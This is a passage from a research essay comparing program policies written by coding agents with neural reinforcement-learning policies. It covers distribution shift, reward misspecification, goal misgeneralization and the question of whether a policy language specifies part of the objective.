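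In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) uses a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, to maintain detectors, tests, logs and replays as well as the controller. Weng calls this heuristic learning. The evidence comes from a blog post and experiment notes that Codex wrote, but the code is public.

In Breakout, the agent's controller got stuck at 387 points because the ball settled into a loop that hit no new bricks. The agent watched the replay and added a rule that sometimes shifts the paddle to break the loop. After further fixes for fast balls and the last few bricks, the controller reached the maximum score of 864.

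That version read the ball's position from the console's memory. The agent then kept the control rules but replaced the memory reader with code that finds colored shapes on the screen. The score fell to 310 but returned to 864 after seven episodes and some adjustment. This is a benefit of modular code when observations change, but it isn't zero-shot transfer because it took further practice and editing.

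For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, a rhythmic gait scored 3,162. The agent then added a planner that tests small corrections in a copy of the simulator before each step, and the mean score eventually passed 6,000. One version of the planner tested 48 corrections over eight steps each, or 384 simulated steps for every real one. The step counts in Weng's log exclude these simulated steps. The planner also needs an accurate model of the robot, and PPO normally does not.

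Weng also ran the agent on 57 Atari games, where it learned faster than PPO at first but then lost its lead. On a scale where 1 is human level, its median score when playing from screen images was 0.32 after about a million steps, well above PPO's at that stage. After 9.7 million steps it was 0.81, while two PPO implementations had reached about 0.88 and 0.92 by 10 million.

None of these games changed between training and test. Weng's instructions also switched off "sticky actions", which randomly repeat some of the player's moves and make memorized routes less reliable. In Montezuma's Revenge, one agent scored 400 points with a fixed sequence of 86 moves that hardly reacts to the game. Such a program would probably fail if an obstacle moved at a different time. Weng warns that code can overfit to particular random seeds, and doubts that Python without a neural network could handle complex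 perception, such as recognizing objects in photographs.

### Flow control, with networks in the same test

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) reports a more closely matched comparison. Its 13 tasks involve controlling simulated fluids, for example by using jets to reduce the drag on a cylinder. Programs and networks had the same observations, actions, rewards and number of simulation steps. The researchers also banned the coding agents from copying the simulator to look ahead, which Weng's Ant controller does.

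The best program beat the best of three deep reinforcement learning algorithms on eight tasks, tied on two and lost on three. These scores are for the original tasks, so they show that the programs controlled the flow well but provide little evidence about distribution shift.

One test put programs and networks through the same change by extending the cylinder task from 80 steps to 400 without altering the controllers. The PPO network lost stability soon after step 80. The program stayed stable, but so did a network trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm. On this task, the training algorithm mattered at least as much as whether the policy was a program or a network. SAC also scored slightly better on the original 80 steps.

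The program for this task also resembles a small neural network. It multiplies each sensor reading by a fitted weight, adds the results, and adjusts the jets according to that sum and its latest change.

The programs had mixed results on harder flows. Garnier and colleagues tested the cylinder program at a Reynolds number of 250 instead of 100, which makes the wake harder to control. Without changes, the program scored −0.62, which they describe as poor, and further search raised the score to 0.24. A program for controlling heat-driven convection did better in a more strongly heated fluid, scoring 0.50 without changes and 0.69 after further search.

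In a third case, Garnier and colleagues had the agent adapt a program for five jets on a falling liquid film to ten jets. The agent kept the program's structure and changed a few constants, including the delay between sensing a wave and acting on it, which it cut from 11 steps to 8. After about 500 episodes, the new version beat the best neural policy. They give no scores for networks carried over and retrained in the same way, so these results don't show that programs are easier to adapt than networks.

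### Where the designers' knowledge went

A Karel program can test only the conditions built into its language, whereas a Python program can compute almost anything from its input. But someone still has to choose that input. For Atari, Ahmed and colleagues used OCAtari, a tool that turns each frame into a list of named objects with positions, sizes and velocities. The tool defines what counts as an object before learning starts, much as "frontIsClear" defines what counts as a wall ahead in Karel.

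The researchers also use the prompt to recommend reacting to the relative positions and speeds of objects, anticipating movement and using a few clear cases. The printed Pong controller matches several of these recommendations, since it predicts where the ball will be and chooses among three cases. For robots, the researchers suggest including periodic terms at two frequencies, and the printed HalfCheetah program does so. Derstroff and colleagues found that relative positions made neural policies much more robust, so the advice may account for some of the programs' robustness too.

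Other systems get more specific help. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025), Kuang, Rong and colleagues wrote a program outline for each Atari game. The Pong outline has one function that predicts the ball's path and another that moves the paddle. The Breakout outline adds a function that picks targets, with a suggestion to dig a tunnel through the bricks. These outlines are similar to the sketches that Verma and colleagues used for racing. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which studies games with several agents, the programs can call ready-made functions for finding paths and aiming.

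| | What the program could read | What else people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues, games | Named objects with positions and velocities | An object library and general advice on control |
| Kuang and colleagues | Objects with positions and velocities | Outline functions for each game and comments on scores |
| *Beyond Scalar Rewards* | The full state of the game | Functions for pathfinding and aiming |
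| Weng, Atari | Screen pixels or console memory | A procedure for testing and recording |
| Garnier and colleagues | The benchmark's sensors | A search procedure and rules for valid controllers |

Only Kuang and colleagues measured the effect of any of this help. Their Pong program reached 7 points with feedback only from short stretches of play. When they added the score from a full game and a written comment on it, the program reached 21. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the comment from that of the score, so the comment may have contributed little.

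The choice of inputs still matters without a hand-built grammar. Garnier and colleagues gave one search extra measurements from across the flow, and its best program scored −0.33, compared with −0.12 for the ordinary sensors. They suggest that the extra information made the search space larger.

However, designers have less to build by hand than they did in 2018, and they can reuse more of it. Ahmed and colleagues used the same general prompt for six Atari games and Flappy Bird, whereas the PID templates for TORCS suit a much narrower range of tasks. Weng's agents also wrote their own object detectors for some games, so people don't always have to provide them.

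### What has the model already read?

A language model's training data may include details of the benchmark used to test it. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro to write a policy for Point Maze, where the policy must move a ball through a maze to a goal. The model had no internet access but reproduced the standard maze layout given in the public documentation. The researchers replaced the maze with one of their own.

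They also created random grids in which some squares might block the agent, send it back to the start or end the episode. They did not explain the types of square to the model. Its programs matched the best of the standard algorithms on all five grids, although on two of them no method came close to the optimum. So the model can do well in an environment it has probably never seen. However, the programs received the map and ran textbook planning algorithms on it, as FunSearch's program did in SparseMaze.

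This background makes "out of distribution" hard to define. Researchers can list the environments used to train a network that starts from random weights. But a controller written by a language model also draws on that model's training data, which outsiders usually can't inspect. Flappy Bird has many public copies and tutorials, and the object names "bird" and "pipe" are enough to identify it. Stronger gravity was new to Ahmed and colleagues' controllers, but the training data of the model that wrote them may have included code for versions with different gravity.

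The Flappy Bird controllers withstood the changes, wherever the idea for them came from. It is uncertain whether the same method would produce equally robust controllers for an unfamiliar task. One could test this by giving the objects neutral names and inventing new rules of motion, but Ahmed and colleagues report no such test.

In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 12 lesser-known games from a programming competition at Tsinghua University. The strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote programs that ranked first against archived human entries in six games. At least one agent came first in five of the six games with the shortest rules, but in only one of the six with the longest. So the agents could succeed beyond Atari, but they had the written rules and practiced against the same opponents that determined their final rank.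 The tests did not change the environment or include a network trained by reinforcement learning.

Written rules can make extrapolation much easier. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares ways of predicting an environment's next state, which is a simpler problem than choosing actions. A program that a language model wrote from the rules was exact even at 100 times the original scale. A network trained on 10,000 examples got 50% of a varied set of cases right at the original scale and none at ten times that scale. The language model could read the rules, but the network had to infer them from examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of code.

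A language model can also apply its knowledge without writing a program. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a language model directly writes and repairs the weights of a neural policy. The paper also examines whether such policies generalize from two transport jobs to three. Experiments like this could separate the value of a language model's prior knowledge from the value of writing policies as code.

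### A poor reward stays poor

Writing the policy in Python doesn't correct a badly chosen reward. Ahmed and colleagues' controller for Humanoid, a simulated person who is supposed to walk forward, earned a return of 473 while moving 0.44 meters backward. It received 512 points for staying alive, and the other parts of the reward subtracted about 39 in total.

Weak optimization may explain some of this result, because a planner with access to the true simulator scored 1,861 on the same task. The one-legged Hopper is a clearer case. Its controller earned 1,155 points over 1,000 steps but traveled only 1.46 meters, since the reward again includes points for staying alive. In HalfCheetah, where the reward is only for forward speed, minus a penalty for effort, the same method produced a controller that ran 213 meters in 1,000 steps.

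## Is designing the language a way of specifying the objective?

Designing the language does specify the objective, in a narrow mathematical sense. Searching only the programs in a language has the same solution as searching all policies with an extra penalty in the objective, and such a penalty can express requirements that an ordinary reward cannot. How much this matters depends on what the language leaves out. In a recent set of games, the language kept programs from matching a network's high-scoring behavior in one game, while in another it steered the search toward the right objects before it had found any reward.

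### The restriction written as a penalty

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π, and let L be the language's policy class. A program search looks for the π in L with the highest J(π). Now define a penalty on whole policies:

P(π) = 0 if π is in L, and P(π) = ∞ otherwise

Maximizing the return J(π) over only the policies in the language gives the same answer as maximizing J(π) − P(π) over all policies, where the penalty P(π) is zero for policies in the language and infinite for all others.

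Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating an objective. They count anything that ranks all the policies in an environment, with ties allowed. J − P meets this definition because it ranks the policies in L by their return and puts all the others in a tie at the bottom. (Their framework covers only policies without memory, so a program that keeps its place in a loop fits only if the state records that place.)

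Defining an objective as anything that ranks all policies makes the definition easy to meet. "Get the highest return with a policy that fits in one megabyte" also ranks all policies, and few people would call file size a goal. Showing that a choice of language meets the definition therefore doesn't establish much. It is more useful to ask which requirements designers can impose through a language but not through a reward.

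P depends on what a program does, not on its wording, so a ban changes P only if it removes a behavior. Banning double negation, for example, leaves P the same because every program that used it has a plainer equivalent.

### What a reward on states and actions cannot express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a Markov reward can capture. Such a reward depends on the current state, the action and possibly the next state, but not on earlier history. In one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward captures it if those policies all earn the highest possible return and every other policy earns less.

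"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that some tasks cannot be specified by a Markov reward. For example, suppose a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable (always north, always east, and so on), but no reward based on the robot's square and move makes those four better than all the others.

The instruction "do not condition on this feature" runs into the same problem. Suppose a robot starts each episode in front of either a red door or a blue door, with equal probability, and then goes left or right once. We want it to ignore the color. Let r_left be the reward for going left at the red door, b_left the reward for going left at the blue door, and so on. With the action at the red door written first, the returns add up as follows:

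```
J(left, left)  + J(right, right) = (r_left + r_right + b_left + b_right) / 2
J(left, right) + J(right, left)  = (r_left + r_right + b_left + b_right) / 2
```

If both color-blind policies earn the maximum M, their returns total 2M. The two color-dependent policies then also total 2M, and since neither can earn more than M, both earn exactly M. The reward therefore doesn't separate the two kinds of policy. No reward can even make both color-blind policies earn more than the other two, because the totals are equal. A language with no test for color solves the problem, since it contains only the two color-blind policies.

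A reward with memory wouldn't help here. The robot sees one door per episode, so even a complete record of the episode doesn't show what the robot would have done at the other door. If the robot passed both doors in one episode, a reward with memory could compare its two actions.

If the designers already know that the robot should go left, however, they can reward it for going left. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any single deterministic policy without memory, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. The designers need the language only when they want to forbid dependence on color and leave the choice between left and right to training.

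Skalse and Abate also prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking that combines several rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. Except in degenerate cases, it can't reproduce strict priority, where any improvement in one reward outweighs every improvement in another. A language imposes a similar priority, because a policy outside the language is excluded no matter how high its return.

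Abel and colleagues also prove a theorem relevant to distribution shift: a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. By contrast, if a language has no color test, policies written in it cannot test for color in any environment.

### Exclusion, blindness and ties

A language can affect the result of training in three ways:

| Effect | Example | Could a reward do the same? |
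|---|---|---|
| It rules out behavior | There is no command for reversing | Usually, with a large enough penalty for reversing |
| It withholds information | There is no test for the color of a door | Not in general |
| It breaks ties | Two programs behave identically in training, and the search keeps the shorter one | No, because both collect the same reward at every training step |

The penalty P covers ruled-out behavior and withheld information. It settles a tie only if the language excludes one of the tied policies. In the earlier Karel example, both "repeat seven times: move" and "while the front is clear: move" are in the language, so P is zero for both. To represent a search that prefers short programs, we need another term:

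J(π) − P(π) − ε × length of the program

Here ε is too small to outweigh any difference in return, so the ε term matters only when returns are equal. But those are the cases where the training reward gives no guidance about behavior elsewhere.

### Fourteen games in one language

The 14 games in Gumin and colleagues' work show several of these effects. They include chasing a target, getting around obstacles and playing football, and they all share one policy language. A program senses its surroundings mainly through rays that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, and each game adds named objects, such as a ball or a goal.

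The researchers searched for programs in three ways. An enumerator tried every program up to a certain size. A coding agent (OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5) wrote programs on its own. In a combined method, the agent wrote an outline with a gap that the enumerator filled. Each method had 20 minutes per game. The researchers also trained PPO networks for 100 million frames, which took 140 minutes on average.

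A policy's official score is its worst result across 5 to 50 random levels. The table compares the network with the best program from any of the searches. It also gives the network's average over levels, but the paper reports no averages for the programs.

| Game | Best program, worst level | Network, worst level | Network, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ButtonCats | 24 | 157 | 172.0 |
| Chase | 8 | 35 | 62.0 |
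| Lawnmower | 60 | 66 | 90.6 |
| Dodgeball | 12 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Pathfinding | 8 | 2 | 7.6 |
| MouseCats | 1,572 | 595 | 3,031.4 |

Over all 14 games, the best program won ten, the network won three, and they tied in Football.

In ButtonCats, the network learned to circle a button and press it rapidly. The program searches found the same trick, but Gumin and colleagues explain that the language prevents programs from pressing as often. They don't say which rule is responsible. It may be that a program must pick a single command (go in a direction, go to an object, or use), whereas the network controls its direction, a forward button and a "use" button separately at every step.

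In this game, more presses always earn more reward, but the language rules out the fastest way of pressing. This limit is a sixfold loss if the game's designer wants a character that hammers a button, but it makes up for a badly chosen reward if the designer would consider the hammering a glitch. The paper doesn't present the limit as a deliberate choice.

This affects which method scores higher overall. If we divide the network's score in each game by the plain enumerator's, leaving out Football because its scores are zero or negative, the ratio averages 1.56. The average falls to 0.63 if we also leave out ButtonCats and Chase, where the network learned to collide with its target several times in quick succession.

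The language helped in Dodgeball. A player must pick up a ball, throw it and hit a moving target before earning any reward, and a network that starts with random actions rarely gets that far. The program search discards any program without a movement command and, in games where "use" has an effect, any program that never calls it. So the search begins with programs that move and use things, and it can easily direct them at the ball and the target because programs can refer to both by name.

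A designer could give the network similar guidance through the reward, for example by adding a small bonus for picking up the ball. Gumin and colleagues did not test this. They also suggest a second explanation for the result, that program search scores whole episodes and so doesn't have to work out which early action led to a late reward. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The network's worst result in Dodgeball was zero, but it averaged 1.9, so it must have scored on some levels. PPO is designed to raise the average return, whereas the program searches directly maximized the worst result. The two methods therefore had somewhat different objectives, even apart from the language.

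### Did the search see the test levels?

Gumin and colleagues appear to have tested programs on the same levels they used to search for them. They use the worst result over the chosen levels both to guide the search and as the score in the results table, and they describe no separate test levels for programs. They also mention sorting the levels so that the search tries the hardest first, which suggests that it used the same levels repeatedly. Their caption for the networks' learning curves, however, specifies fresh seeds.

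Reusing levels favors programs by an unknown amount. A program that succeeds on a random level half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of succeeding on five in a row. The enumerator tested about two million programs per game on average, and some games used only five levels, so a few programs may have scored well by luck. Running the final programs on new levels would be an easy way to check this.

### Banned patterns

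The language also has dozens of exclusions outside its grammar, which Gumin and colleagues call antipatterns. When the enumerator builds an expression that matches one, it discards that expression and every larger expression that would have contained it.

The savings can be enormous. In a toy grammar, an expression is either x or f(E, E), where each E is another expression. The number of expressions of depth at most d is

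N(d) = 1 + N(d − 1)²

which gives 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 for depths 1 to 6. If we ban f from appearing as the second argument of another f, only six expressions remain at depth 6.

Many of the real bans remove only duplicates. "Not not A" means the same as A, and an if-statement with a negated condition means the same as one with its branches swapped, so these bans leave P unchanged. Others are design choices, as the researchers acknowledge. For instance, a program cannot measure the distance from a held object to something else, because the distance from the character holding it is usually good enough. That is reasonable for a ball, which is close to the hand that holds it, but in a game with long poles it would prevent a program from reacting to the tip of a pole.

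The coding agent can add its own bans for a particular outline, so a language model makes some of the design decisions during the search. With this option switched off, scores fell in eight games and stayed the same in six. The bans therefore appear to help the search find good programs, but this test does not show which behaviors they remove.

The grammar also limits numbers, since it contains a single constant, 2.5, which a program can double or multiply. A short program can make a mouse flee when a cat comes within 2.5 or 5 units, but not 3.5. The threshold trades safety against time spent collecting cheese, so the language also restricts the available compromises. The researchers list this as their main limitation.

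### A language without pedestrians

The same kind of limit could do real harm. Imagine a language for driving whose programs can read the car's speed and its position in the lane, but have no way to detect a pedestrian. At each crossing the car either drives on or slows to a walking pace. Driving on through an empty crossing earns 1, slowing down earns 0.2, and a collision costs C. A pedestrian is present 1% of the time, and the car hits the pedestrian if it doesn't slow down. The expected returns are:

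| Cost of a collision, C | Always drive on | Always slow down | Slow down only for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.992 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.992 |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 0.20 | 0.992 |

The language can express "always drive on" and "always slow down". If C is above 79, always slowing down is better, so a large enough penalty makes the car safe. But no value of C makes the car slow down only when someone is there, even though that policy has the highest return in every row.

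The car could avoid pedestrians without a word for them if the language had a general test for obstacles ahead and the sensor behind that test detected people. Even with a test named "pedestrianAhead", the car could still hit a child if the sensor missed children.

A published language for factory scheduling has a similar gap, though it has caused no harm so far. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) search for programs that decide which job each machine should do next. A program reads five summary measures, such as the share of machines that are free, and chooses among five established rules, such as "first in, first out" or "shortest processing time". The reward is the negative of the time needed to finish all the jobs.

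None of the readings or rules involves a deadline, which suits the present reward because it doesn't depend on deadlines either. If a factory later added a penalty for late deliveries, a new search could favor rules that happen to reduce lateness, but no program in the language could identify an urgent order, however large the penalty.

### When several goals fit the training data

Even a language with the right tests may not be enough. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The networks still got past the obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, formally defines such a failure as one where the policy behaves as if it were maximizing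 some other reward R′ in both training and test environments, and this looks like maximizing the true reward R in training but not in testing.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a network learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem. The training reward had not specified whether color or shape mattered, and the network went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases.

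A language can answer this question in advance:

| What programs can test | Where a program that solved training goes |
|---|---|
| Color only | The yellow gem |
| Shape only | The red line |
| Both | It depends on which program the search finds |

The designer who chooses color or shape supplies information about the goal that the reward lacks. Langosco and colleagues similarly write that more varied training or a different inductive bias (a learner's built-in preference among solutions that fit the data) "may be necessary to specify the intended OOD behavior". More variety helped in CoinRun, where putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error.

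The driving example can fail in the same way. Suppose we add a test for pedestrians to the language, but no pedestrians appear in training. "Always drive on" and "slow down only for pedestrians" then earn the same return, and a search biased toward short programs will select "always drive on".

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) counts a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system is capable of achieving the intended goal in the test environment. By that definition, a car whose language lacks the test has a capability problem instead. Adding the test to the language removes that problem but makes goal misgeneralization possible.

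### The case against calling it an objective

One objection is that a language limits the means while the reward still ranks the outcomes, just as a speed limit affects how people drive to work but not where they are going. This is right in everyday speech, and it points to a practical difference. A bad reward gives high scores to bad behavior, but if the reward is sound and the evaluation includes the cases that matter, a bad language leads to low scores because even its best program does poorly. At the collision costs in the table, the car without a pedestrian test never earns more than 0.89, although 0.992 is possible.

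But someone has to know that 0.992 is possible. In ButtonCats, a score of 24 might have seemed good if Gumin and colleagues had not also trained a network. When two policies tie in training, their training scores give no basis for choosing between them.

Means and outcomes can also be hard to separate. In TORCS, Verma and colleagues credited the programs' success on new tracks partly to the restricted language, but Rajabpour and colleagues later got similar results from most of their competent networks by changing one number in the reward. A language can't always make up for a bad reward, though. The Humanoid controller from the previous section was written in Python, and it still collected points for staying alive while moving backward.

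Another objection is that a grammar is short and open to review. Anyone can read the five readings and five rules of Hu and colleagues in a minute and notice that deadlines are missing. Gumin and colleagues' grammar fits on less than a page. Nobody can review a trained network's preferences this way. However, a full review also has to cover the code behind each sensor and, for the 14 games, dozens of banned patterns in a separate code repository. Omissions from a list are also harder to notice than its contents.

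A third objection is that neural architectures do the same thing less visibly, since they also fix a policy class. I think this is correct, but it extends the claim to neural policies instead of refuting it. A large network can approximate almost any continuous function of its inputs, so its architecture usually rules out little. Its designers withhold information mainly through the choice of inputs, and when several policies perform equally well in training, the one that gradient descent finds depends on biases that nobody has written down. A language excludes more behavior than this, but it does so explicitly.

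### Do researchers examine their languages?

Most papers in this literature give reasons for the language they use, and several have tested changes to it. The stronger claim, that designers specify part of the objective without examining it, is therefore unfair as a generalization.

| Paper | Reason for the language | Changes the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues, 2018 | PID controllers are standard in control engineering | Removing the sketch; removing if-statements |
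| Verma and colleagues, 2019 | As above | Regression trees instead of PID controllers |
| Inala and colleagues, 2020 | State machines suit repeated maneuvers | None found; they varied the training method |
| Trivedi and colleagues, 2021 | Karel has loops and conditions and isn't tied to one task | None found; they varied the embedding and the baselines |
| Gumin and colleagues, 2026 | One language for all games, limited sensing, easy transfer to other software, efficient search | Removing the coding agent's own bans |

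Hu and colleagues take their five measures from earlier scheduling research and their five rules from industrial practice, so other people had already tried both.

About seven papers are too few to estimate a reliable rate, and the table may miss tests in appendices. But all the tests it lists measure either whether the search still finds a good policy or how well that policy scores. None of them identifies desirable behaviors that the language excludes, or checks whether a person would agree with how the language settles ties. Researchers have studied how their languages help the search, but have hardly examined what those languages imply a policy should do.

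### What an examination would include

Most of the checks below need only the existing simulator and some patience.

- Write the intended behavior by hand as a program in the language, and score it. If nobody can write it, the language excludes it. If it scores lower than a program nobody wants, the reward is at fault.
- List pairs of situations that call for different actions, such as a crossing with a pedestrian and one without. Compare the readings that a program would receive in each. If all the readings match and the program has no useful memory of earlier steps, it can't act differently in the two situations.
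- Sort the banned patterns into those that remove duplicates and those that remove behaviors. Lift the second group one at a time, and repeat the search.
- Train a network or search a broader language with the same reward, then watch it play wherever it scores much higher. It has found either a useful behavior that the language blocks or an exploit that the reward pays for.
- Keep several programs that tie for the best training return, and run them on new levels, in larger rooms and with altered objects. Where they behave differently, the training reward has not settled what the policy should do, and a person has to decide.
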